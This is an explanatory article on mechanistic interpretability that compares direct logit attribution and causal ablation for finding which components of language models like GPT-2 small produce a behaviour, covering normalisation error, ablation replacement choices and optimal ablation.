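# Direct logit attribution and causal ablation: two ways to find the model components responsible for a behaviour

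## What does it mean to ask which component is responsible for a behaviour?

Direct logit attribution and causal ablation are two methods for finding which parts of a language model produce a given behaviour. Both come from mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Developers design the training process but not the mechanisms it produces, so a trained model is a very large collection of unlabelled numbers. Anyone who wants to know why a model completed a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John" first has to narrow down where to look. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, call this step localisation and count it as a basic goal of the field.

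The two methods can identify different parts of the same model. Much of the disagreement arises because "responsible" can mean several things that are easy to confuse. Distinguishing them requires some knowledge of how a language model is built and how to measure a behaviour as a number.

### A transformer as a sum

The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, like GPT-2 and most large language models since. Such a model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. It keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each token position. This vector starts out as the embedding, which encodes the token and its position. It then passes through a stack of layers, each made up of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, a small conventional neural network).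 The attention layer and the MLP layer each compute a new vector and add it to the existing one.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing itself, and the layers pass information to one another through it. At any position, its last value is

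final vector = embedding + outputs of all attention layers + outputs of all MLP layers.

The sum can be split further, because an attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head moves information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one. Elhage and colleagues showed that the layer's output is a sum with one term per head. The separate terms are hard to see in textbook descriptions, which join the heads' results end to end and multiply them by one large matrix. An MLP layer likewise splits into neurons, each of which adds its own vector. GPT-2 small, the 124-million-parameter model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so 144 heads and 12 MLP layers write to its residual stream. A "component" can be a head, a whole attention layer, an MLP layer or a neuron.

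After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the final vector, and a matrix called the unembedding turns it into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. The final vector is a sum, and multiplying by a matrix preserves sums, so each logit is also a sum if the normalisation scale is held fixed. The logit for "Mary", for example, adds up contributions from the embedding, a certain head in layer 9, and every other component of the model.

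However, a component's own term in the sum includes only its direct effect on the answer. Every component reads the stream before it writes to it. A head in layer 9 reads a vector that already contains the output of all the layers below, and what it writes depends on that vector in a highly nonlinear way. An early component can therefore affect the answer directly, through the vector it sends down the stream to the unembedding, and indirectly, by changing what later components compute.

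Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that heads, neurons and layers are divisions of the architecture, and that what a network learns may not divide up the same way. Single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to spread over more than one layer. Researchers still use these units because each adds a separate vector that they can read or replace.

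### Turning a behaviour into a number

To find which components are responsible for a behaviour, we first need a way to measure the behaviour. In the standard example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary". Wang and colleagues named the task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, while John is the subject. A simple rule for solving it is to list the names so far, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the other. They generated the prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and used only names that form a single token, so that each name has one logit.

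Their main measure was the logit difference, Mary's logit minus John's. It is positive when the model gives Mary a higher probability than John. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average difference of 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3% of them. The ratio of the two probabilities is the exponential of the logit difference, so a difference of 3.56 makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John. However, the average probability of the correct name was only 49%, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to".

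Mary's logit alone would be a simpler measure, but its level means little because adding 1 to every logit in the vocabulary leaves the probabilities unchanged. Some components may also raise the logits of all names at once, like a head that Zhang and Nanda imagine. Such a head helps the model predict that a name comes next, but it doesn't help it choose between Mary and John. If the head adds 2 to both logits, its measured contribution is 2 using Mary's logit but 0 using the logit difference.

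Accuracy has a different problem, because it changes only when the model's top answer changes. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026), GPT-2 small got 0.0% of a set of small addition problems right, so ablation could not lower its score. It got 99.5% on a word-copying task, where removing a head could make the model much less confident without changing its top word. The log probability of the correct answer still changed in both cases. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that, between these extremes, accuracy can also attribute the whole effect to whichever component happens to make the correct answer the top one.

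Probability is continuous, but it distorts the size of a component's effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on how high the other components have already made it. In terms of logit difference, a component that writes 1 in Mary's favour scores 1 whatever the other components do. Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda altered the prompt so that the correct name's probability fell to 0.03 on average, a harmful head could lower it by another 0.03 at most. They found only one of the two heads already known to push against the correct name when they measured probability, but found both when they measured logit difference.

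The logit difference can rise because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong one's fell. In a run where the model gives John a much higher logit than Mary, almost any crude damage will bring the two logits closer together. This moves the difference towards Mary even though nothing has specifically promoted her name, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately. The choice of wrong answer also determines what the experiment tests. Comparing Mary with John tests how the model picks between names, but shows little about how it predicts that a name should come next.

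### Three meanings of "responsible"

Someone who says that an attention head in GPT-2 small is responsible for "Mary" may mean that the head *writes the answer*. In an ordinary run, the vector it adds at the last position raises Mary's logit relative to John's. This claim is about what happened in that run, so we can check it without changing the model.

Someone who says a head is responsible for an answer may mean that the model would not have given that answer without it. This is a claim about a hypothetical run in which the head's contribution is missing. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) defines head ablation as removing a head, measuring the change in performance, and inferring how necessary the head was.

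Or they may mean that the head *can restore the answer* in a run that lacks it. To test this, a researcher changes the second "John" in the prompt to "Mary", so that the drink should now go to John. The researcher runs the model on the original prompt and saves the head's output, then runs the model on the altered prompt. A third run uses the altered prompt again, but with that one head's output replaced by the saved one. If the answer returns to "Mary", the head's saved output was sufficient to restore it. Replacing activations with those from another run is called activation patching, and Zhang and Nanda study this three-run form of it.

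A toy circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda shows why a component that passes one of these tests may fail the others. In this circuit, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using only two parts. An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A later neuron responds to the combination of "Nobel" and "Peace" and raises the logit of "Prize".

The neuron is responsible in every sense, but the head is responsible in only one. The head writes "Nobel", not the answer, "Prize". Removing the head makes the answer disappear, because the neuron needs both "Nobel" and "Peace". However, putting the head's output back into a run on two random words does not restore the answer, because "Peace" is still missing.

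Suppose instead that a final component needs only one of two earlier components, A or B, to write the answer. Removing A has no effect, since B is still there. But in a run that lacks both, restoring A brings back the answer, even though A neither writes the answer nor is needed for it. Heimersheim and Nanda expect real transformers to contain both heads that depend on earlier heads and redundant heads that can replace each other.

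Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the reasoning behind ablation to David Hume, who in 1748 described a cause as something such that, "if the first object had not been, the second had never existed". David Lewis turned the idea into a formal theory in 1973. Its well-known gap is overdetermination, where an effect has several causes and each would have been enough alone. If two stones hit a window together and either would have broken it, removing just one would not have saved the window, so by this test neither stone broke it. A researcher who removes components one at a time can overlook redundant causes in the same way.

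### What each method measures

Direct logit attribution takes the vector that a component wrote during an ordinary run and passes it alone through the unembedding. This gives the amount that the component directly added to each logit, and so to the difference between the Mary and John logits. A single run gives a score for every component.

Ablation means running the model again with a component's output replaced by zeros, an average or a value from another input. The change affects all later components, and the score is the resulting drop in the logit difference. Each component needs at least one separate run, so testing every head in GPT-2 small takes at least 144 runs.

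Attribution tests whether a component writes the answer, and ablation tests whether the model would lose the answer without it. In the Nobel example, attribution would find only the neuron, while ablation would also find the head. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) call these "two natural-seeming measures of importance", and they had expected the two to agree much better than they did in a 7-billion-parameter model.

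Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, describes confusing the two as a recurring failure of interpretability work, in which researchers "read off a contribution and report it as if it were a cause". Nadaf studied two reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. In neither did a component's attribution predict the effect of replacing its output with one from a worse answer.

A drop in performance under ablation does not show that the component serves that behaviour in particular. Huang selected the five heads in GPT-2 small whose removal most harmed performance on the copying task. On fresh examples, removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, against 0.03 for heads chosen at random. But removing the same heads also lowered the log-probability of the right answer on arithmetic by about 0.27. The gap between the tasks was not clearly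 larger than for random heads, and it shrank in a bigger rerun. These heads mattered to copying, but perhaps only because they matter to many other tasks as well.

### Why the choice matters

The right sense of "responsible" depends on what the researcher wants to do. Someone who wants to suppress a behaviour needs to find a component that the behaviour cannot do without. Kadem and Zheng review work that reduced toxic outputs by intervening on selected heads. Such an intervention would achieve little if other heads supplied the same output once the selected ones were off. For monitoring, a component that writes the answer is a natural place to attach a detector, because its output can be read on every run. But if the model has a second route to the same answer, a detector on the first will sometimes miss the behaviour.

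Explaining a model usually requires identifying more components than pruning or editing it does. Mueller illustrates this with Pythia 70M, a small model that continues numbered lists correctly. An earlier analysis kept only the features (learned patterns of activity inside a layer) that affected the final output. It found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing feeding into it. Mueller repeated the analysis with that feature's activation as the target instead of the logit difference, and found the missing steps. Features in the first layer detect particular numbers, those in the next layer detect runs of numbers, and those in the layer after that detect increasing runs. Mueller suggests that the components that affect the output may be enough for pruning or editing a model. Predicting how the model will behave on new inputs requires knowing at least some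 of the steps that lead up to those components.

Surprisingly, locating a fact in a model barely helped predict how well editing a given layer would change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, a version of the restoration test that blurs the subject of the sentence with random noise, restores the original activations of a few layers, and measures how far the right answer recovers. They then overwrote the facts with false ones by editing the weights of a single layer. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8%. At layer 6, the editing method's default, the edits achieved 99% of the possible change on average, and they did slightly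 worse on the facts that tracing placed most firmly there.

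## How does direct logit attribution work, and how exact is it?

Direct logit attribution is mostly simple arithmetic because the final residual stream vector is a sum with one term per component. The normalisation step just before the unembedding complicates this, because it divides the whole vector by a number that depends on all the components. The method therefore treats that number as a constant.

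### One run, a score for every component

GPT-2's normalisation step, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which leaves out the subtraction and the bias and divides by the root mean square of the entries. In both versions, the division is the only step that a researcher cannot merge into the neighbouring weights, as Elhage and colleagues explain in an appendix.

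The unembedding holds one vector per vocabulary token. A token's logit is the dot product of this vector with the normalised residual stream, which means multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results. To find which components of GPT-2 small favour "Mary" over "John" as the word after "John gave a drink to", a researcher takes these steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the vector that each component writes at the last token, "to".
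2. Save the number by which the final normalisation divides at that token, written σ.
3. Multiply the gain into the unembedding vectors. With LayerNorm, also subtract the average entry from each saved vector.
4. Subtract John's unembedding vector from Mary's, and call the result u.
5. Take the dot product of each component's vector c with u, and divide by σ.

A component's score is therefore

DLA(c) = (c · u) / σ.

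For example, suppose a model with RMSNorm has a residual stream with only two entries, which ends at (7, 1). One head added (6, 0), and everything else added (1, 1). The root mean square of (7, 1) is 5, so if u is (1, 0), the head scores 6/5 = 1.2 and everything else scores 1/5 = 0.2. These scores sum to the full logit difference of 1.4.

In a real model, too, the scores of the embedding, the heads and the MLP layers, plus the bias terms, add up exactly to the logit difference. The bias terms can be large. According to the *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the interpretability library TransformerLens, the bias in GPT-2 small's final LayerNorm raises John's logit by about 1 relative to Mary's, regardless of the prompt. The tutorial cancels this out by using each prompt twice, once with each name as the right answer.

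Once the researcher has saved the vectors and σ, each score takes only one dot product. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) relied on this in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* to study how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla picks the right letter in multiple-choice questions. Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so they could score 5,120 heads and 80 MLP layers from a single run. When they averaged the scores over 128 questions, 45 of these components supplied 80% of the total positive contribution to the right letter.

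The scores can also help choose between explanations. The TransformerLens tutorial considers two ways GPT-2 small might avoid answering "John". An MLP layer could delete John's name from the residual stream at the end, or an attention head could attend to the name that isn't repeated and copy it. High scores for heads that attend to "Mary" would favour the second explanation, which the tutorial reports as correct, while the first would be favoured if MLP layers had the highest scores.

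### From the logit lens to single components

Direct logit attribution grew out of the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The logit lens unembeds the residual stream after an intermediate layer, as if the model ended there. This gives a provisional prediction for each layer. In GPT-2, the early predictions are often nonsense, and the later ones gradually settle on the final answer.

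Elhage and colleagues used the same linear structure but argued that the residual stream "isn't actually the fundamental object to study", since it is a sum of the outputs of heads and neurons. They unembedded each of those outputs separately. One of their figures shows a "logit effect" for a head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. To get the logit effect, they multiplied the head's output by the unembedding and took the value for the actual next token.

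They worked with small models that had at most two layers and no MLP layers, and left normalisation out of their main equations. In these models they could trace the terms back further, to the input tokens. The embedding's own term, for example, depends only on the current token, so it can only reflect which words tend to follow that token, as "Obama" follows "Barack". In the Mary and John prompt, this term reflects what tends to come after "to", and has no information about who was at the store.

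*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of open models. Even where the logit lens seems to work, different layers may represent the same feature differently. The tuned lens adds a trained translation step before the unembedding. Sharkey and colleagues note that this decodes the stream more accurately but shows less faithfully when the model has finished its computation.

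This drift between layers is less of a problem for direct logit attribution if the aim is only to measure the direct effect, because an early head's output is still a term in the final sum that the model multiplies by the unembedding. But the tokens that this output seems to promote may be a poor guide to what it represents. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) therefore includes a tuned-lens version of its scores to address a bias that affects heads in early layers. A trained translation may also pick up what later layers usually do with a vector, and the score then no longer measures only the direct effect.

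### Choosing the direction and the position

A component's score depends heavily on the direction u. The simplest choice is the unembedding vector of a single token. This could be the correct answer or, as in McGrath and colleagues, the token to which the model assigns the highest probability. They also subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, because raising every logit equally changes no probability.

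Lieberum and colleagues compared this with subtracting the average over only the four answer letters, A to D. The table uses made-up numbers to show how much the choice matters when the right answer is B.

| What the component does | B's logit alone | B minus vocabulary average | B minus average of A–D | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 to every token | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds 2 to A, B, C and D | 2 | about 2 | 0 | 0 |
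| Adds 2 to B only | 2 | about 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Takes 2 from A only | 0 | about 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

The component in the second row promotes letters as answers but doesn't favour any one of them. It gets a full score if we subtract the vocabulary average and zero if we subtract the average of the four letters. Lieberum and colleagues subtracted the four-letter average to study how the model chooses between answers, and they recommend that a full investigation look at both scores. The last row shows a risk of using a single wrong answer for comparison. The component scores high against A but would score zero against C or D.

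The position also matters, because the model predicts the word after "to" from the residual stream at "to". Suppose a head detects at the second "John" that the name has already occurred. It writes its output to the residual stream at that "John", so it can affect the answer only if a later head moves the information to the "to" position. Its direct effect on the answer is therefore zero by construction, however much the answer depends on it. Multiplying its output by the unembedding would instead give its contribution to predicting the word after "John".

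Splitting each head's score by the tokens it attended to helps show where its contribution came from. A head's output is a sum of terms, one for each earlier token, so the same dot product can be applied to each term. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) adds up the resulting scores over stretches of the prompt to compare how much two sources of text contribute to the first token of the response.

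Each piece belongs to a position, but a position's vector soon contains information from other words. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, correct for this by estimating how much of each vector comes from each input word. If a word makes up half of a vector that adds 10 to a logit, and a quarter of another that adds 4, they credit the word with 5 + 1 = 6. They applied this to GPT-2 small's preference for "has" over "have" after "A report about the Impressionists", a logit difference of 3.1. The corrected scores showed that the model relied on "report", the singular noun that determines the verb, rather than on the nearer plural, "Impressionists".

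The direction u can also come from outside a vocabulary. A reward model computes its score for an answer by multiplying its final vector by one output vector. Nadaf's version of the method uses this output vector in place of the unembedding. A 12-layer reward model then has 25 component scores (one for the embedding and one for each attention and MLP layer) plus a bias, whereas a language model of the same depth has 25 for every token in its vocabulary.

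A logit difference compares two directions in one run, while a reward difference compares a better and a worse answer along one direction, which takes two runs. If the model has a final normalisation step, each run has its own σ, so a component that wrote the same vector in both runs could still seem to favour one answer.

### What the fixed scale leaves out

In the two-entry example, the head scored 1.2 out of a logit difference of 1.4 in Mary's favour. If we remove its vector from the final sum, (7, 1) becomes (1, 1), and the root mean square drops from 5 to 1. The logit difference is then 1/1 = 1, so it has fallen by 0.4 rather than 1.2. This is because the head had also made the vector longer, so the normalisation divided every other contribution by 5 instead of 1.

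Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, set out the two quantities side by side. Let r be the final residual stream vector, c a component's output, LN the final LayerNorm and W the unembedding. The exact direct effect is

DE(c) = LN(r) · W − LN(r − c) · W,

while direct logit attribution uses

DLA(c) = LN_saved(c) · W,

where LN_saved divides by the σ from the original run. The exact version lets σ change when the component goes, but holds the outputs of all the other components fixed.

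They calculated both for every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, using the logit of the actual next token. The average gap between the two was 49% of the average size of the direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. The errors didn't follow a consistent proportion, so multiplying all the scores by a constant would not correct them.

A little algebra shows why the error can be so large. If σ′ is the scale after removing the component, and we leave the final bias aside, then

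DE(c) = DLA(c) − (σ/σ′ − 1) × (logit − DLA(c)).

The error is the relative change in scale multiplied by the other components' total contribution. Even a tiny change in scale can therefore matter when a component's own contribution is small and the logit is large. For one prompt in the TransformerLens tutorial, Mary's logit was 18.09. If a head added 0.2 to that logit, and removing the head shrank the scale by 1%, the other contributions would grow by about 0.18 and almost cancel out the loss of 0.2.

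Direct logit attribution is much more accurate for the same head when applied to the logit difference, which is only 2.74. The rescaling then makes up for only about 0.03 of the 0.2. Baroni and colleagues measured single logits, so their 49% may well overstate the error in studies that use logit differences. It is hard to say how much smaller the error would be, since many heads also contribute less to a difference than to a single logit.

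Some neurons work almost entirely through the scale. Baroni and colleagues looked at three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium. These neurons have large output weights but move all the logits by about the same amount, so any score based on a logit difference or a centred logit will be close to zero. But a large output also increases σ, which brings the logits closer together and makes the model less confident. Fixing each neuron at its average activation made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect in a version without LayerNorm.

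The exact direct effect is not much harder to calculate than the approximation. The formula needs only r and c, which the researcher has already saved, so each component takes one more normalisation and no further run of the model. However, the exact effects don't add up to the logit. In the two-entry example, they are 0.4 for the head and about −0.01 for everything else, while the logit is 1.4. Direct logit attribution does give a complete breakdown of the logit, but it only estimates what would happen if a component's vector were missing, which the exact formula calculates correctly.

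### Removing LayerNorm from the model

Baroni and colleagues got both properties by changing the model. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed number, its average over many tokens. Doing this everywhere at once ruins the model, so they replaced one LayerNorm at a time and fine-tuned the model in between, for a total of 300 training steps for GPT-2 small. With a constant scale, the two formulas are mathematically the same, and the measured error was 0%. The error was 58% in a control model given the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the improvement.

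The cost is small but not zero. They measured it as loss, the average negative log probability of the next token, where lower is better:

| GPT-2 small | OpenWebText | The Pile, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.10 | 2.79 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 3.01 | 2.81 |
| Without LayerNorm | 3.08 | 2.88 |

Even the model without LayerNorm beats the original on OpenWebText, because it was fine-tuned on that kind of text. On the filtered version of the Pile, another large text collection, its loss is 0.09 higher than the original's, so it gives the right token about 8% less probability on average (as a geometric mean). Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap to the control model. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the loss on the filtered Pile rose by only 0.03. But on the unfiltered Pile, a handful of sequences pushed this model's average loss up to 130, because it gave extremely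 high probability to wrong tokens.

A bigger concern for interpretability is that the new model differs from the original. Baroni and colleagues found that the internals were similar, but they advise caution in using their models as stand-ins for the originals. The versions without LayerNorm were all noticeably overconfident, and their confidence neurons no longer had any effect. Even if an attribution is exact for the new model, researchers would still need to check it against the original.

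Most studies use the normal model and accept the approximation. Lieberum and colleagues defend it for Chinchilla, where replacing any one component's output with its output on another question barely changed the final scale. They warn that it may fail for components in the last few layers, which make up most of the final vector, particularly when the researcher replaces their outputs with zeros. Their finding is compatible with the large error in GPT-2 small for two reasons. Chinchilla has about 35 times as many heads, so each one should affect the scale less. Lieberum and colleagues also swapped in a similar vector, which changes the length of the sum less than removing a vector, as Baroni and colleagues did.

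Some recent work simplifies further by leaving out the normalisation, as in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* and the main scores in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*. Leaving out σ doesn't affect the ranking of components within a single run and position, because normalisation would divide all their scores by the same σ. It can affect rankings across prompts, because σ varies between them. Leaving out the gain is riskier, unless the researcher has already merged it into the unembedding, because the gain scales some entries of the vector more than others.

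### What even an exact score cannot measure

Correcting these errors, or removing LayerNorm, brings the score closer to the direct effect but no closer to the total effect, which also includes the indirect effect. Sharkey and colleagues point out that unembedding a vector cannot measure the indirect effect.

Some components affect the answer almost entirely indirectly, through later components. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), which translates small transformers into readable programs, gives the example of an MLP layer whose output reaches the answer through a later attention head. Because the head transforms this output, a researcher has to apply the head's transformation before the unembedding to see what the MLP layer contributes along this route. Applying the unembedding directly captures only a "side-effect", and the resulting list of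 promoted tokens may look meaningful even though it has little to do with the component's real role. Other components matter because they determine where a later head attends, and their outputs need not resemble any answer token.

Results from Baroni and colleagues' models also show that the two problems are separate. Besides direct logit attribution, they tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of activation patching without a separate run for each component. Unlike direct logit attribution, it is meant to include effects that pass through later layers. Removing LayerNorm eliminated the error in direct logit attribution but made attribution patching no more accurate, probably because the attention and MLP layers are also nonlinear. To measure the effects that pass through later layers, researchers have to change a component's output and rerun those layers.

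## How is a component ablated, and when does the ablation itself mislead?

Ablation captures the indirect effects that direct logit attribution leaves out, but it has to put something in place of a component's output. Later components then respond to the replacement as well as to the loss of the original. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) write in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* that "ablation is not removal". Setting a component to zero, for example, shifts the activations that later components receive away from their usual range.

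### One replacement, then a rerun

To ablate a head in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John prompt, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Run the model normally and record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
2. Run it again on the same prompt, leaving everything before the head as it was.
3. Overwrite the head's output with a replacement value.
4. Let all later heads, MLP layers and normalisation steps recompute from the changed residual stream.
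5. Subtract the new logit difference from the old one.

If M(x) is the logit difference on prompt x, and M(x; c ← a) is the logit difference when component c outputs a instead of its usual vector, then

ablation effect(c) = M(x) − M(x; c ← a),

usually averaged over many prompts. If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 2.5, the effect is 1. A negative effect means that the model did better with the replacement than with the head's real output.

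Step 4 separates ablation from the exact direct effect, where all other outputs stay fixed. Path patching falls between the two, sending the replacement to one chosen later component while all the others still receive the original. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for telling apart two arrangements that look identical under ordinary ablation: one where A affects the answer only through B, and one where A contributes to the answer directly while B reads A's output and strengthens or weakens the signal.

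The replacement value is one of several choices in an ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six, including which token positions to change and whether to ablate a whole component or a single connection between two components. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same set of choices. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model and task.

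### Cutting in the right place

Researchers usually ablate a head with a hook, which is code that can read or overwrite the values passing through one point in the model. Huang found that a natural way to place the hook ablates the wrong thing.

Each of the 12 heads in a GPT-2 small attention layer produces 64 numbers. The output projection, the matrix that combines the heads' results, turns these 768 numbers into the 768 that the layer adds to the residual stream. The first 64 numbers belong to the first head before the projection, but afterwards every number contains something from all 12 heads. A hook that zeroes the first 64 numbers of the layer's final output therefore removes a small part of every head's contribution and leaves most of the first head's intact.

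For example, suppose two heads produce the numbers 3 and 1, and the projection outputs their sum and difference, (4, 2). Zeroing the first head before the projection gives (1, −1). Zeroing the first number after the projection gives (0, 2), which isn't the output of either head alone.

Huang found this error in existing code and measured its effect. Across all 144 heads on a word-copying task, scores from the wrong hook had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads shared none. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001. The wrong version runs without an error message and produces a plausible ranking, so a researcher could easily miss the mistake. Huang's code therefore includes a test on a tiny model, which checks that the hook changes only the requested head's numbers and that the output returns exactly to normal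 once the hook is removed.

### What to put in the gap

Zero ablation is the simplest option, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation. A head may add nearly the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt, and later components can then depend on that vector as a fixed part of their input.

An appendix to *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, makes this precise by splitting a head's output into its average over a reference set of prompts and its deviation from that average on the current prompt:

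c(x) = μ + δ(x).

Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation replaces the output with μ, so it removes only δ(x), the part that differs between prompts.

The effect of mean ablation therefore depends on which prompts go into the average. As Miller and colleagues explain, mean ablation deletes the information that varies across those prompts and keeps whatever they share. If every prompt ends just before a name, the average output of a head that signals "a name comes next" will still carry that signal. Ablating the head will then have little measured effect, even though the model depends on it. Using an average over ordinary text instead would remove most of the signal.

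Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on another randomly chosen prompt. The replacement is a value the component actually produces, but it can be inconsistent with the rest of the run. The Mary and John prompts differ in wording, so a vector from the word "bone" in one sentence may be inserted at an unrelated word in another.

Counterfactual ablation avoids much of this by replacing a component's output with its output on a prompt that differs in only one respect. For "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using "The Louvre is in" to find the components that handle the landmark, or the same sentence in Italian to find those that handle the language. Ablating components that respond the same way to both prompts, such as any that signal the answer is a place, has no effect. The method works best when the prompts line up word for word, which many behaviours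 don't allow. Adding "not" to a sentence, for instance, shifts every later word by one position.

| Ablation | Replacement | What a large effect indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | The model relies on the output, including its constant part |
| Mean | Average over a set of prompts | The model relies on how the output varies across those prompts |
| Resample | Output on a random prompt | The model relies on the output matching the current prompt |
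| Counterfactual | Output on a matched prompt | The output carries the fact that differs between the prompts |
| Optimal | The fixed vector that does least damage | No fixed output could do the component's job |

### Testing for necessity and for sufficiency

All of these replacements damage a normal run, so they test whether the component's usual output is necessary. Activation patching can also test whether that output is sufficient, by restoring it in a run on a corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first approach noising and the second denoising. They stress that the two aren't symmetric, as the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit and the pair of redundant components showed earlier.

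Denoising also attributes to a late component what earlier components computed. The saved output comes from a run on the correct prompt, so it already contains the results of their computation. Restoring a neuron in the last layer may therefore bring back the answer even though that neuron could not have computed it alone.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a common overstatement. A researcher patches a set of components, sees the behaviour change, and reports that the set is *the* mechanism. This claim implies that the behaviour needs those components and that no others could produce it, but the experiment shows only that intervening on them is one way to change the output. The paper recommends testing in both directions as a practical step towards supporting the stronger claim.

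Researchers can also test a proposed circuit (a group of components that supposedly produces the behaviour together) by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. Miller and colleagues point out that this differs from restoring the group in a corrupted run, where the restored outputs can also travel along connections that aren't in the proposed circuit. Corrupting every connection outside the circuit in a normal run blocks those routes, so it is a stricter test.

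### Lost information and false information

An ablation can lower performance even when the model didn't need what the component computed, because the replacement value can itself do harm. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) splits the drop into *deletion*, the harm from losing the component's information about the prompt, and *spoofing*, the harm from false information in the replacement. The replacement may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it may conflict with the other components' outputs and produce a state that never occurred in training.

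They illustrate this with a model that has only two possible inputs and relies on a single component to tell them apart. It answers A to the first input and B to the second, each with certainty. If the component's information disappeared, a sensible model would give each answer a probability of one half, and the loss (the negative log probability of the original answer) would be about 0.69. But if the component outputs its value for the second input while the model processes the first, the model is certain of B and the loss is infinite. The model has lost the same information in both cases, so all the extra loss comes from spoofing.

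To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, Li and Janson look for the best performance the model could reach without the component's information. Optimal ablation replaces the output with a fixed vector a*, chosen to minimise the average loss over the task:

a* = the a that minimises the average of L(M(x; c ← a), M(x)).

Here M stands for the model's whole output distribution, and L measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the original model's (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Because the vector is the same for every prompt, it contains no information about the current prompt. Gradient descent adjusts the vector, starting from the mean.

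No replacement that ignores the current prompt can do less damage than a*, the vector used in optimal ablation. Zero and mean ablation each use one fixed vector, and a* is by definition the fixed vector that does the least damage. Resample ablation uses many vectors, so its effect is the average of their individual effects, none of which is smaller than the effect of a*. If one of these methods gives a larger effect than optimal ablation, Li and Janson attribute the whole excess to spoofing, since both methods remove all the information about the prompt.

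They applied these methods to every head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task:

| Ablation | Average effect | Optimal effect as a share of this one (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

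For the median component, spoofing accounted for at least 89% of the effect of zero ablation, 82% for resampling and 67% for mean ablation. Zero ablation also ranked the components quite differently from counterfactual ablation, so multiplying its scores by a constant wouldn't correct them.

Resampling does more damage than mean ablation, probably because it changes a component's output more. The average squared distance from a component's output to its mean is its variance, while the average squared distance to its output on another random prompt is twice the variance. If the loss grows roughly with the square of the change, resampling should have about twice the effect of mean ablation. The median component's shares, 33.0% and 17.7%, are close to that ratio.

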